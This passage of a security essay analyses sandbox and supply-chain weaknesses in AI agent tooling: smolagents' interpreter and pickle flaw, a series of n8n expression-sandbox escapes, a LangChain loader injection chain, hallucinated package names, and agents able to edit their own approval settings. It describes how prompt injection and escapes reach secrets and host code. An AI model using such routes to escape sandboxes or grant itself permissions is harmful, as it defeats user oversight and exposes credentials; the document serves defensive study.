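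These early versions underestimated the range of possible attackers. They attributed harmful code to a tampered model, which was unlikely if the developer chose a well-known one, and did not mention prompt injection. The April 2025 version mentioned prompt injection, ordinary model errors and attacks by members of the public on agents open to them. But it kept the statement that its examples of malicious code would require a tampered model. Williams's tests that summer used ordinary models, and JFrog's escape needed only an injection.

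The library's reference pages were less cautious than the tutorial. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* page for version 1.25.0, released in May 2026, still said that the restrictions on imports and built-in functions made the interpreter "suitable for running untrusted code". The page for version 1.26.0, released 15 days later, said that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and told developers to use a remote executor for untrusted code. The project's description on PyPI also warns that the interpreter "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary".

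The new wording is more accurate, but the local interpreter is still the default. The first example in the project description creates an agent with a web search tool and does not specify an executor. A developer who copies it gets an agent that reads web pages written by strangers and runs the resulting code in the interpreter that the description later warns about.

### The case for keeping the interpreter

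An interpreter that an attacker can escape may still be worth having, because most bad code does not come from attackers. A model might write an infinite loop, or import a forbidden module to clean up a folder. Such code isn't designed to get around the restrictions, so a plain error message is usually enough. Hugging Face reports that it used the interpreter on a variety of tasks without observing any damage. This is decent evidence about accidents, though it is the developer's own account and not a test. It isn't evidence about attacks, since there may not have been any.

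The interpreter also needs no container or cloud account, and it keeps variables between steps, so the model can reuse the list of travel costs after an error. Remote execution was harder to set up, especially for an agent that manages other agents. In early versions, smolagents sent the agent's state and the model's code to the sandbox but kept the secret keys outside. Code that called another agent then failed because that agent had no key to access its model. Hugging Face's workaround was to run the whole system inside the sandbox and pass the key in. This allowed agents to call each other, but it also put the key in the same sandbox as the model's code.

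The interpreter can fail to prevent even accidental damage. In Hugging Face's example, an agent allowed to use an image library could fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures. Each save is permitted, and 10,000 saves are far below the limit of a million rounds. Williams recommends the local interpreter for development and a container or remote sandbox for production, which seems sensible as long as the agent under development doesn't read untrusted pages.

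### Results that carry code

A remote executor sends the model's code to another environment, such as a Docker container or a virtual machine run by a cloud company. The result comes back as a string of bytes, which the agent's process turns back into a Python object. smolagents used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, to do this. Pickle can handle almost any object because the saved data may include instructions for rebuilding it, which Python follows when it loads the data. These instructions can call functions, so loading a pickle from an attacker can run the attacker's code.

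This made the sandbox much less useful. Suppose the code from the comment cell runs in a container and cannot reach anything outside. It can still prepare a "result" that contains more code. When the agent loads that result to find the average travel cost, the added code runs in the agent's process, outside the container and next to the agent's secret keys, even though the container worked as intended.

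Peter Girnus, Demeng Chen and Brandon Niemczyk reported the flaw in December 2025. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025), the bug-bounty programme that received the report rejected it the next day as out of scope, and Hugging Face then closed it as a duplicate. The Zero Day Initiative published its notice on 18 December, before there was a fix. huntr lists an earlier report of unsafe pickle loading, from July 2025, which it had marked "informative". OSV's *PYSEC-2026-543* (2026) gives the December flaw the maximum score of 10.

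Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.25.0, released in May 2026. The executors now label each message as safe data or pickle, reject unlabeled messages, and refuse pickle unless the developer has enabled it (Aikido, 2026). The default format is JSON, which can represent numbers, text and lists but cannot encode an instruction to call a function. The travel-cost average passes through unchanged. An object that the library cannot safely convert to JSON causes an error, so the model's code has to reduce it to plain data before returning it.

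Developers who need the old behaviour can set `allow_pickle=True`. Hugging Face advises them to do so only if they "fully trust the execution environment", but people usually use a sandbox because they can't trust the code inside it.

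## n8n: from filtering JavaScript expressions to isolating them

A model writes the code in smolagents, but a person usually writes it in n8n, an open-source platform for automating office work. The user builds a workflow by connecting nodes, such as one that reads incoming email, one that uses an AI model to classify it and one that adds a row to a spreadsheet. Data often needs a small adjustment as it passes between nodes, which the user can make with an expression, a short piece of JavaScript between double curly brackets. To add 20% tax to a travel cost, the user types `{{ $json.cost * 1.2 }}` into a node's settings, and the n8n server evaluates it every time the workflow runs.

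n8n explains in its version 2.0 notes that expressions rely on evaluating strings as code. It has disabled such evaluation by default in the Code node, where users write longer scripts. The server also stores the encrypted passwords and keys for the services its workflows use. Security Joes, a security company whose findings The Hacker News (2026) reported, warned that an attacker who could run commands as the n8n process might obtain the encryption key and decrypt all the stored credentials.

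### How the older engine rewrote an expression

Until version 2.35.0, the n8n server by default ran expressions in its own process and relied on a language-level sandbox to contain them. Nehorai (2026) described the sandbox's layers in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*. Nehorai, who works for JFrog, had also found the second smolagents flaw.

The engine first replaced global objects, which any JavaScript code can normally use. On a server, one of these is `process`, which describes the running program and can give code access to the operating system. n8n gave expressions a substitute containing little more than the platform and version numbers, and emptied or removed other dangerous objects. The engine then searched the expression's text for one property name that code could use to reach JavaScript's `Function` constructor from an ordinary object. That constructor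 turns a string into running code, much as `eval` does, so n8n refused to run any expression in which the search found a match.

Next, an n8n library called Tournament parsed the expression into a syntax tree and rewrote parts of it. In the tax example, it changed `$json` into a lookup in the workflow data n8n had supplied. It was meant to treat every other free name the same way, so that an expression mentioning `process` would get the harmless substitute. Tournament also blocked access to properties on a denylist. Some expressions compute a property's name only at runtime, for example to read whichever column the user has selected. Tournament couldn't check these names in advance, so it inserted a call to a function that would check them at runtime. n8n then passed the rewritten code to the `Function` constructor.

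Unlike a filter that only accepts or rejects code, rewriting can make a dangerous name harmless and let the rest of the expression work. But the ordinary JavaScript engine ran the rewritten code at full speed and with the server's permissions. Anything that Tournament overlooked therefore kept its normal meaning, whereas `LocalPythonExecutor` in smolagents stopped at any operation its developers had not defined.

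Let S be the set of constructs that the parser accepts, and C the set that the rewriter handles correctly. The rewriter is safe only if

S ⊆ C

A language has a finite number of constructs, and a developer can test them one by one, so this condition looks more achievable than the one for a denylist of harmful programs. But "correctly" also covers what each construct does with every value it might receive at runtime, and there is no finite list of those values.

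### The assumptions that failed

Between December 2025 and September 2026, n8n or outside researchers disclosed at least ten flaws in how n8n evaluated expressions. According to GCVE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-68613, n8n could evaluate an expression in a context not sufficiently isolated from the server's runtime. A user who could edit workflows could therefore run arbitrary code with n8n's privileges. The fix added safeguards to the existing design. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

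In January 2026, Nehorai got past the strengthened engine through a flaw, CVE-2026-1470. The checks blocked a certain word as the property of an object but allowed it as a name on its own, which is usually harmless. However, JavaScript's deprecated `with` statement can make a plain name refer to a property, and n8n's developers had not accounted for it. Both the parser and the JavaScript engine still accepted the statement. Nehorai suggests that the developers may have ignored it because programmers are discouraged from using it.

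CVE-2026-25049, disclosed in February, came from an assumption that property names would always be strings. n8n's developers write in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable should hold. Staicu (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n* that the function that checked property names declared its input to be a string and looked for that string on a denylist. But TypeScript enforces declarations only when developers build the program, and then discards them. An expression could therefore supply a value that wasn't a string and matched nothing on the list, but that JavaScript later converted into a forbidden name. The repaired function checks the type while the program runs.

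eSecurity Planet's *n8n Flaw Puts Hundreds of Thousands of Enterprise AI Systems at Risk* describes a different chain of weaknesses under the same CVE number. n8n had patched that one in December, and researchers bypassed the patch within 24 hours. The filter looked for the usual syntax for reading or changing a property, but JavaScript also has built-in functions that can change one without using that syntax.

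Later in February, n8n fixed CVE-2026-27577, in which the rewriter left a reference to the real `process` object unchanged. Security Joes tested that fix and found another escape in July. *CVE-2026-72765* (2026), from CERT.hr, lists the escape under the number it received in August. The rewriter had an explicit rule to skip part of one kind of function, so names there kept their ordinary meaning. The attack also needed a gap in the property checks, which again covered only the usual syntax. "Neither alone is sufficient. Neither was covered by tests," Security Joes researchers told The Hacker News. n8n added a rewriting rule for that kind of function. The Hacker News compared the source code before and after this fix and confirmed the first gap, but not the whole attack.

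Another vulnerability disclosed in July, CVE-2026-65591, was in the code that handled property names calculated at run time, where Staicu had also found the type error. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* (2026) notes that the older engine was still the default in the affected versions. n8n recommended that users who could not upgrade immediately switch to its new isolated engine, according to Corgea's *n8n*, a copy of the advisory.

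Four more flaws followed in September. In one, the rewriter overlooked names in several less common positions in code. Lutra Security's *n8n before 2.36.2 Expression Sandbox Bypass via SpreadElement* (2026) explains that an expression could use this to alter the server's own objects, and the changes affected the whole process until it restarted. Another flaw was in `$fromAI`, which lets an AI model fill in a tool's settings. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85169* (2026) attributes it to n8n accepting reserved words as the name of a value to be filled in, which could return a reference to one of the server's own objects.

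The other two flaws, both described in Lutra Security's *n8n* (2026), let an expression replace functions that the engine itself used. In one, an expression could replace the standard JavaScript function that n8n used to put text safely inside quotation marks when it generated the rewritten code. Code that n8n generated later would then contain the attacker's instructions. In the other, an expression could replace the function that checked property names.

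| Flaw | Published | Assumption that failed | Fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | December 2025 | Expressions run apart from the server's runtime | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-1470 | January 2026 | A plain name cannot refer to a blocked property | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | February 2026 | Property names are always strings | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 | "critical" |
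| CVE-2026-27577 | February 2026 | The rewriter redirects every reference to `process` | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | 9.4 |
| CVE-2026-65591 | July 2026 | The check on calculated property names is complete | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 | 8.9 |
| CVE-2026-72765 | July 2026 | Part of one kind of function needs no rewriting | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-85165 | September 2026 | The rewriter covers every position a name can occupy | 2.36.2 | 7.2 |
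| CVE-2026-85169 | September 2026 | A requested name refers only to supplied values | 1.123.73, 2.35.4, 2.36.2 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-86083 | September 2026 | Built-in functions stay as they were | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-86076 | September 2026 | An expression cannot replace the checking function | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 | 8.7 |

Most of the later flaws still let an attacker run code on the server, so their lower scores do not show that the problem was fading. The scores also come from different versions of the severity scale, with version 3 used for the first flaw and version 4 for those from July onwards. Thorough tests of each construct might have caught several of the later flaws, including the function that the rewriter skipped. They would have helped less with the replaced functions, because no single construct was at fault. The expression and its filter shared one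 set of objects, so an expression that could alter those objects could alter the filter.

### A filter for Python

n8n's Code node lets users write Python as well as JavaScript. n8n no longer runs the Python in Pyodide but in a task runner, a separate process that executes users' scripts. The runner checked each script's syntax tree first. By default, it allowed no imports at all, not even from Python's standard library, and it blocked 22 built-in functions, including `eval`, `exec` and `open`. Nehorai thought that this looked "extremely restrictive", but escaped from it anyway. The flaw is CVE-2026-0863, with a severity score of 8.5, and n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2.

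Part of the escape used Python's text formatting, which can look up an object's attributes but returns them only as text, and text cannot be called as a function. Since version 3.10, however, one of Python's standard errors has carried a reference to the object that caused it. Nehorai combined the two features to obtain the object itself without using any function on the denylist.

Nehorai concludes that filters on the syntax tree are sensitive to changes in the language. A rule that is safe for one version of Python may be unsafe for the next. The principle is right, but this example fits it only loosely. Python 3.10 came out in October 2021, well before n8n introduced the runner, so n8n's developers had overlooked something already in the language, just as they had overlooked the deprecated statement in JavaScript. A filter's author has to know everything the current interpreter accepts,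 including old features, and repeat the work at each upgrade.

How much damage an escape could do depended on where the runner was. In "internal" mode, n8n starts the runner on the same machine and under the same user account as the main program. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this mode "insecure by design", because code that escapes the filter has the same access as n8n itself, including to stored credentials. In "external" mode, the runner has its own container beside n8n's, and an attacker would need a second escape to leave it. Both modes apply the same filter.

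According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, a later flaw in the Python runner could let an attacker take over the whole n8n host in internal mode, whereas in external mode the attacker might reach or interfere with other tasks on the runner. The flaw is still serious in external mode if several people share the runner, but the credentials on the main server are out of immediate reach. n8n still lists internal mode as the default, although it advises against using it in production, has deprecated it from version 3.0 and plans to remove it.

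### What an isolate separates

Expressions are usually much shorter than scripts, and a workflow may evaluate many of them, so sending each one to another container would probably be slow. n8n instead built an engine that keeps expressions in the same process but runs them in an isolate, a separate instance of V8, the JavaScript engine used by Node.js and Chrome. Isolates became the server's default in version 2.35.0, according to n8n's *Expression engine*.

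*Heaps of Built-in's* (Haynes, 2026) explains that ordinary JavaScript programs share a heap, the region of memory that holds almost all of a program's objects. Untrusted code can move from one object in the heap to others, much as it could in smolagents. Programs also share built-ins, the standard objects and functions that JavaScript provides, and any program can change them. If an expression replaces the standard function for going through a list, n8n will run the replacement, with the server's permissions, the next time it goes through a list of its own.

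An isolate has its own heap and its own built-ins. An expression inside it can still replace the function for looping through lists, but this changes only the isolate's copy. No references connect the two heaps, so the expression can't follow a chain of them back to the server's objects. This removes the condition that several of the earlier escapes relied on. According to Lutra Security's record, the September flaw involving the replaced quotation function did not affect the isolated engine.

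The history of vm2, a widely used JavaScript sandbox, suggests that similar protection is hard to get without separate heaps. vm2 tried to keep untrusted code apart from its host inside one V8 context, and Haynes counts more than twenty documented escapes. The vm2 project warns users that researchers will probably find more, and lists isolates among the stronger alternatives.

n8n did not discard its older filters. n8n explains in the documentation for its isolate runtime that Tournament still rewrites each expression before it enters the isolate, and that a function inside still blocks dangerous properties. As an additional layer, a filter with gaps can do some good, since an attacker then has to get past both. The isolate also has limits that the older engine lacks: by default, n8n stops an expression after five seconds and gives each sandbox 128 MB of memory.

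Users can instead choose QuickJS, a different JavaScript engine that n8n has compiled to WebAssembly. Since version 2.41.0, QuickJS has also been an option in the browser, where n8n evaluates expressions to show a preview while users edit a workflow. n8n "strongly recommends" QuickJS for the preview, but the older engine is still the default there. The September flaw involving the replaced checking function affected the preview as well as the server, so an expression that one user saved could run code in a colleague's browser.

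### What still has to cross

Expressions need to read workflow data to be useful. To calculate tax on a travel cost, for example, the isolate has to get the cost from the server and send back the answer. The two share no objects, so n8n needs a bridge to carry values between them.

To save time, the bridge first sends the isolate only the structure of the data (the names of an object's properties and the length of each list). The expression sees stand-ins for the values, called proxies. When it reads `$json.cost`, the proxy calls a function on the server, which fetches that one value and passes it into the isolate. The expression can therefore make code outside the isolate run, though only code that n8n has chosen to expose. The developers of isolated-vm, the package that n8n uses to create isolates, warn that using it "does not automatically make your application safe". They advise against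 letting untrusted code get hold of the objects that the package uses to connect the isolate to the code outside it.

n8n's bridge had a flaw of its own. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026), published on 22 July, explains that an expression could misuse the way the isolated engine fetched items from a list. This gave it a reference to one of the server's built-ins, which it could then alter in the main n8n process. That is the kind of contact that separate heaps are supposed to prevent, and the advisory classes it as a sandbox escape. The reported consequence was denial of service, meaning that an attacker could stop n8n from working. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.67, 2.31.5 and 2.32.1, before it made the isolated engine the default.

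An outage can be costly for a company that runs its business processes through n8n, but it is much less serious than the code execution that most of the older engine's flaws allowed. An attacker who crashes the server does not get its stored passwords, and an administrator can restart it. Administrators who could not upgrade immediately that July faced conflicting advice. One advisory recommended switching to the isolated engine to avoid code execution, while the other, which Corgea reproduces, suggested disabling that engine to avoid the outage. For versions affected by both problems, such as 2.30.0, the isolated engine would have been the better choice.

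A more serious flaw appeared in isolated-vm in August. The package copies values between isolates using C++ code that has direct access to both heaps. Endor Labs, the security company that published Haynes's article, found that untrusted code could exploit this copying code and potentially take control of the host program. V8's separation of memory had not failed. The package's maintainer fixed the flaw in versions 6.2.0 and 7.0.1. Haynes lists n8n among the software that uses or recommends isolated-vm but does not say whether n8n's expression engine was exposed.

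So an isolate leaves developers with less to defend, though it does not make expressions safe by itself. Under the older design, they had to anticipate everything JavaScript could do with any object in the server's process. Now they need to secure the bridge and keep up with fixes to isolated-vm and V8. Keeping up with fixes may become harder, because vm2's documentation describes isolated-vm as in maintenance mode.

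### Who could write the expression

All ten flaws in the table required the ability to create or edit workflows, which normally means having an account on the n8n server. n8n's *Security Advisory* on the exploits that followed CVE-2025-68613 recommends giving this permission only to fully trusted users if an immediate upgrade is impossible. The requirement makes the flaws harder to exploit than the Flowise flaws that needed no login. But in a company where many employees build workflows, any one of them, or anyone who stole one of their passwords, could have reached everyone else's credentials.

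In one case, n8n also evaluated text from outsiders. OSV's *CVE-2026-27493* (2026) describes a flaw in the nodes that create web forms, with a severity score of 9.5. If a workflow displayed a visitor's answer in a later form, n8n could evaluate that answer as an expression, even if the visitor had no account. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27493* (2026) adds that this required a particular workflow configuration, and that running code on the server also required a separate sandbox escape. n8n fixed the form flaw in the same February releases as one such escape, CVE-2026-27577.

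The form flaw did not involve a language model, and there appears to be no published case of a prompt injection reaching n8n's expression evaluator. The `$fromAI` flaw comes closest, since that function is meant to receive values from a model, but VulnCheck's *n8n before 1.123.73 Remote Code Execution via $fromAI Prototype Leak* describes an attacker who can build workflows, not one who plants text for a model to read. A prompt injection could reach the evaluator if a company lets an AI agent edit its workflows. The agent would then have a permission that n8n advises giving only to fully trusted people, and any expression it saved would run every time the workflow ran.

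## LangChain's object loader: controlling what may be imported

An n8n expression reaches the server as code, but much of what an agent runs starts as only a name, which the programming language uses to find the code. When the spreadsheet agent writes `import statistics`, Python first looks in a cache of modules it has already loaded. If the name isn't there, Python normally searches a list of locations in order, called the search path, and runs the first matching file from top to bottom. The functions and other objects defined in that file then become available to the agent's program.

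Let N be the set of names the agent may load, and r(n) the code that Python finds for the name n at the moment of import. An import allowlist, like the one in smolagents, checks that

n ∈ N

but not that r(n) is the code the developer had in mind when adding n to the list. To check this as well, the developer needs a record of the approved code, c(n), and a test that

r(n) = c(n)

The code behind a name can change while the list of names stays the same. Dower (2018) noted in *PEP 578*, a proposal for the Python language, how easily this happens when someone alters the search path or puts a file earlier on it. Programmers do this by accident when they name a script `random.py` and then try to import Python's `random` module, because Python finds the script first.

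### Data that looked like an object

LangChain, whose maths chain ran the model's code, also has a loader that imports classes (the code that defines types of object) by name. Its core package, langchain-core, converts objects such as messages and prompts into a storable form with the functions `dumps` and `dumpd`, and rebuilds them with `load` and `loads`. The stored form is a dictionary, a set of labelled values, which includes the name of a class, the arguments for building the object, and a reserved key that marks the dictionary as a LangChain object. The loader imports the class and runs its constructor, the function that sets up a new object, so the stored data determines which code runs.

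A dictionary of ordinary data can also contain the reserved key. `dumps` and `dumpd` should have escaped any such dictionary, marking it as plain data, but they did not, so the loader could not distinguish it from an object that LangChain had saved. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the severity of this flaw at 9.3 out of 10. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported it, attributes it to "the absence of code" in the saving functions. People looking for such flaws usually study the loading functions, and nobody had noticed this one in two and a half years.

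Suppose the spreadsheet agent uses an affected version of LangChain and streams a record of its progress to the manager's screen:

1. The supplier's comment cell influences the model's reply. Besides its text, a reply in LangChain has fields for additional information, and the injection affects what goes into them.
2. LangChain saves the reply as part of the streaming. One of the fields contains a dictionary with the reserved key, and `dumps` leaves it as it is.
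3. LangChain loads the saved reply again. The loader finds the key and builds the object that the dictionary describes.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which identifies these response fields as the most common attack route. The advisory also lists message histories, caches and an older version of LangChain's event streaming among the affected features. An application that loaded only data it had saved itself was still vulnerable if a model had influenced any of that data.

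The loader already built only classes from packages that LangChain trusted, so an attacker could not call any Python function they liked, which the pickle format would have allowed in smolagents. Cyata found that building most of these classes did no harm, but building one, which connects to a cloud model service, sent a network request to an address taken from its arguments. By default, the loader could also fill in an argument from the environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts and that often include secret keys. An attacker could combine these features to obtain a key without seeing the agent's replies.

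The confirmed danger was the theft of secrets, and running arbitrary code was harder. One permitted class was a prompt template that could use Jinja2, a template language that can run Python when a program fills in the template. Cyata did not find a way to trigger this through loading alone, so the application would have had to fill in the template afterwards.

LangChain released the fix in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, within three weeks of Cyata's report in December 2025. `dumps` and `dumpd` now correct the original mistake by escaping dictionaries that contain the reserved key. The maintainers also restricted the loader in case hostile data reaches it by another route. By default, it now builds only classes from langchain-core, doesn't read secrets from the environment, and rejects Jinja2 templates. Developers who need other classes must add them to an allowlist. GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6*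 lists similar changes for a closely related flaw in LangChain's JavaScript version, and adds that a missing secret there now causes an error instead of being ignored.

The new allowlist is shorter, and it lets developers permit only the classes their application needs. The old one covered packages whose authors LangChain trusted, but a trustworthy author may still have written a class that contacts the network. An application that saves and reloads messages, for example, can now permit only the message classes.

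Some of LangChain's own code did not use the new defaults. GCVE's *GHSA-PJWX-R37V-7724* (2026), published in May, describes older parts of the framework that could still call the loader with its broadest setting, which permitted every class on LangChain's list. Attackers could again make the loader build trusted classes with arguments they chose, though not arbitrary Python objects. Intruder, a vulnerability monitoring service, lists 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 as the fixed versions.

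### Packages that models invent

The LangChain loader could only build classes that were already installed, but an agent can also fetch new code while it works. If an import fails because a module is missing, the agent may install a package from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on these registries, and neither reviews first-time uploads. This makes slopsquatting possible, in which an attacker registers a package name that a model tends to invent and waits for an agent or a programmer to install it.

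Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models coding questions, some from the programming forum Stack Overflow and some that another model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. This produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so they also asked each model which packages it would need, once showing it the code and once repeating the original question. They checked the answers against lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm.

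Of the 2.23 million package references the models generated, 440,445 (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. Many of the errors recurred, which makes them more useful to an attacker. When the researchers reran 500 of the prompts that had produced a nonexistent package name, ten times each, 43% of the names appeared every time and 39% never reappeared.

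Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. In 199,840 answers, the share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% to 5.0% across the models, about the level of the commercial models in the earlier study. Open models had done far worse than commercial ones in that study, but DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%, fell within the range of the four newer commercial models. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of four AI companies.

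These figures come from a revision in November 2026, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Earlier versions counted some correct import statements as inventions, because a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, `import yaml` works after installing PyYAML. Churilov suggests that the same mismatch helps explain why different models invent the same names, since many tutorials refer to a package by its module name.

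So far, few people seem to be exploiting this. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. Churilov also accidentally published the list of names shared by all five models, and it stayed online for six months. People registered those names no more often than the unpublished ones, although the study was too small to detect anything but a large increase. More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

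Both studies tested models without tools. An agent that can search a registry may invent fewer names, but finding a package there does not show that it is safe, because an attacker may already have registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's computer, half of the invented names already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes.

Agents can also pick up a bad package name from documentation written in good faith, without the model inventing anything. Many software companies publish a file called llms.txt, which tells AI agents how to install and use their products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 of these files in 2026 and found 237 references to packages that were missing, mistyped, hosted elsewhere or out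 of date. They published test packages that would contact them when run, and the first contact came four minutes later. Agents at several Fortune 500 companies ran the code. The researchers also found one case where someone had already used the method to spread real malware.

### What pins, hashes and registries guarantee

Suppose the spreadsheet agent needs a currency conversion package called FooProject, a placeholder name from the documentation for pip, Python's package installer. The agent's developer has tested version 1.2 and wants the agent to keep using that version.

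If the developer's list of requirements gives only a package's name, pip will normally install the newest version. If an attacker takes over the project and publishes a malicious version 1.3, new installations of the agent will include it. Pinning the version, as in `FooProject == 1.2`, prevents this. According to Debian's copy of the pip documentation, a developer who pins a version must still trust the registry and the certificate authorities that vouch for its identity. The developer also relies on the registry to block changes to a package that keep the same version number, and PyPI does block them.

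A hash removes the need for most of this trust. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing the file changes the hash. The developer records the hash of the version 1.2 file they tested. Before installing a download, pip calculates its hash and stops if the two differ, which protects the agent even if an attacker controls PyPI. According to pip's *Secure installs*, adding a hash to one requirement turns on checking for all of them, so pip also checks the packages FooProject depends on. By default, pip may run a package's code during installation. Developers can prevent this by accepting only pre-built packages, but the code will still run when the agent imports it.

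A hash cannot show that version 1.2 was safe to begin with. If FooProject's author was an attacker, the malicious file would still match its hash. A hash also helps little if the agent can edit the list of requirements, because an injected instruction could lead it to add a malicious package along with its correct hash.

An approved registry is a private server that holds only packages someone has chosen to admit. If the agent can't reach PyPI directly and the model invents a package name, the installation fails even if an attacker has registered that name on PyPI. The protection depends on how good the review is, and every package and update takes time to review.

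| Event | Version pin | Hash | Approved registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker publishes a malicious version 1.3 | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | Keeps it out unless a reviewer admits it |
| An attacker replaces the version 1.2 file on PyPI | Relies on PyPI to prevent it | Keeps it out | Keeps it out if the server has its own copy of the original |
| Version 1.2 was malicious from the start | No protection | No protection | Depends on the review |
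| The model invents a name that an attacker has registered | Helps only if the agent cannot add packages | Helps only if the agent cannot add packages | Keeps it out |

The pip documentation presents hashes as a way to avoid running a private server. That makes sense for ordinary software, whose developers know in advance which packages it will need. But when an agent chooses packages as it works, its developer cannot record hashes for packages they did not expect it to use. The developer can either run an approved registry or install a fixed set of packages beforehand and block any others. The fixed set is simpler and would be enough for an agent that only summarises spreadsheets.

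### When a trusted module changes during a session

All of these checks happen before or during installation. If the agent's code can write to the folder where Python keeps its modules, it can change FooProject afterwards, and the next program that imports the package will run the altered version. The allowlist still permits the import because the package's name is the same, and pip does not recheck the hash at import.

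*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a Trend Micro report by Park on assistants that run code, described this risk in OpenAI's ChatGPT Data Analyst. The assistant ran each user's Python in a container, where a web application passed files and code between ChatGPT and the Python process. The user's code could not open the application's folder, but the application loaded Python modules from a shared environment where, according to Park, an attacker could tamper with them. Injected code could therefore replace a module that the application would later load.

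Park describes this hijacking only briefly and gives more detail on a related attack, in which an indirect injection started a background program that replaced the links in documents the user uploaded. The program ran until the session ended, which could take several hours. OpenAI's system then reset the container and stopped any background programs. Such a reset also removes altered modules, but it would not clean a skill library, which has to persist between sessions. Park's tests date from 2024, so the details of OpenAI's system may have changed.

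Park recommends stricter file permissions and file integrity checks. The simplest way to apply this to modules is to make their folders read-only for the account that runs the model's code, and to keep folders the agent can write to off the search path of any program with greater privileges.

### Checks while the program runs

Python can also check code at import, using two features that Dower proposed and Python 3.8 added. One is the audit hook, a function that Python calls when a program does something notable, such as importing a module, opening a file or running a string as code. The hook can record the event or stop it. Python reports an import before it finds the module's file, so a hook that uses only this event can restrict imports by name but cannot examine the code.

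The other feature, the verified open hook, receives the path of a file whose code Python is about to load, and it can refuse any file whose contents do not match an approved hash. This is the test r(n) = c(n) from the start of the section, and it would catch a module that had changed since installation. The hook does not cover strings passed to `eval` or `exec`, so a developer also needs the audit hook for those.

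Dower mainly wanted to help defenders notice an intrusion, and did not claim that either feature could confine malicious code. According to the proposal, every past attempt to sandbox the standard version of Python had failed because Python itself needs the functions that a sandbox has to block. For example, removing the ability to compile text into code would also stop Python from importing modules from source files.

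Some people tried to use audit hooks as a sandbox anyway. vstinner (2021), a Python developer, reported that Python's security team received several reports of supposed flaws after a hacking contest built a challenge on the hooks. *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* later added a warning to Python's documentation that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from within Python. Security-sensitive hooks have to be in place before Python starts, and the developer should also remove modules that can change arbitrary memory.

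Node.js has a permission model that can restrict a program's access to files, the network and other programs. Node.js' *Permissions* compares it to a "seat belt" that stops trusted code from doing something by accident, and offers no guarantee against malicious code. One documented gap is that the model follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, even when they lead outside the permitted folders. Another is that a restricted program can make a different Node.js program belonging to the same user open its debugging interface, which the Node.js developers leave to the operating system to prevent. The permission model would therefore not have been a dependable fix for Flowise, where an attacker's Python code could reach the Node.js host.

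Deno, which blocks this kind of access by default, has a more ambitious aim. Its *Security and permissions* describes that aim as running code with "minimal risk of harm to the host machine or network". Its import rules depend on how the program specifies the module. If the name is written out in the source, Deno loads the module without checking permissions, even from the internet. If the program works out the name while running, Deno checks whether the program has permission to read that file or import from that address. An agent's developer can use this check to limit dynamic imports.

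Once a module has loaded, though, it has the same permissions as everything else on its thread (a single sequence of execution within a program). Deno cannot give the currency package less access than the agent code that imports it, unless the developer moves the package to a separate worker. Code the agent runs with `eval` also has the agent's permissions. If the agent may start other programs or load native libraries (compiled machine code), it can easily escape the restrictions. Deno's documentation advises treating either permission as full access.

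Deno's developers advise anyone running hostile code to supplement Deno's permissions with the operating system's own restrictions and a virtual machine or similar environment. They also offer a separate service, Deno Sandbox, which runs each job in its own virtual machine and which they describe as "designed for untrusted or AI-generated workloads". LangChain's loader could search environment variables for secret keys. Deno Sandbox keeps keys out of those variables and inserts them only into requests to addresses the developer has approved.

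## Copilot and Kiro: agents that could edit their own settings

Like a list of approved packages, most of the settings that limit a coding agent are stored in files. Some settings control which commands the agent may run without asking. Others list programs that the agent or the code editor starts automatically. An agent that can edit these files can give itself permissions that its user never granted.

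Let W be the set of files the agent can write without approval, and G the set of files that govern what it may do or which programs start. The user's approval protects them only if

W ∩ G = ∅

GitHub Copilot and AWS's Kiro both failed this test, because each could write to at least one file in G.

### How Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts

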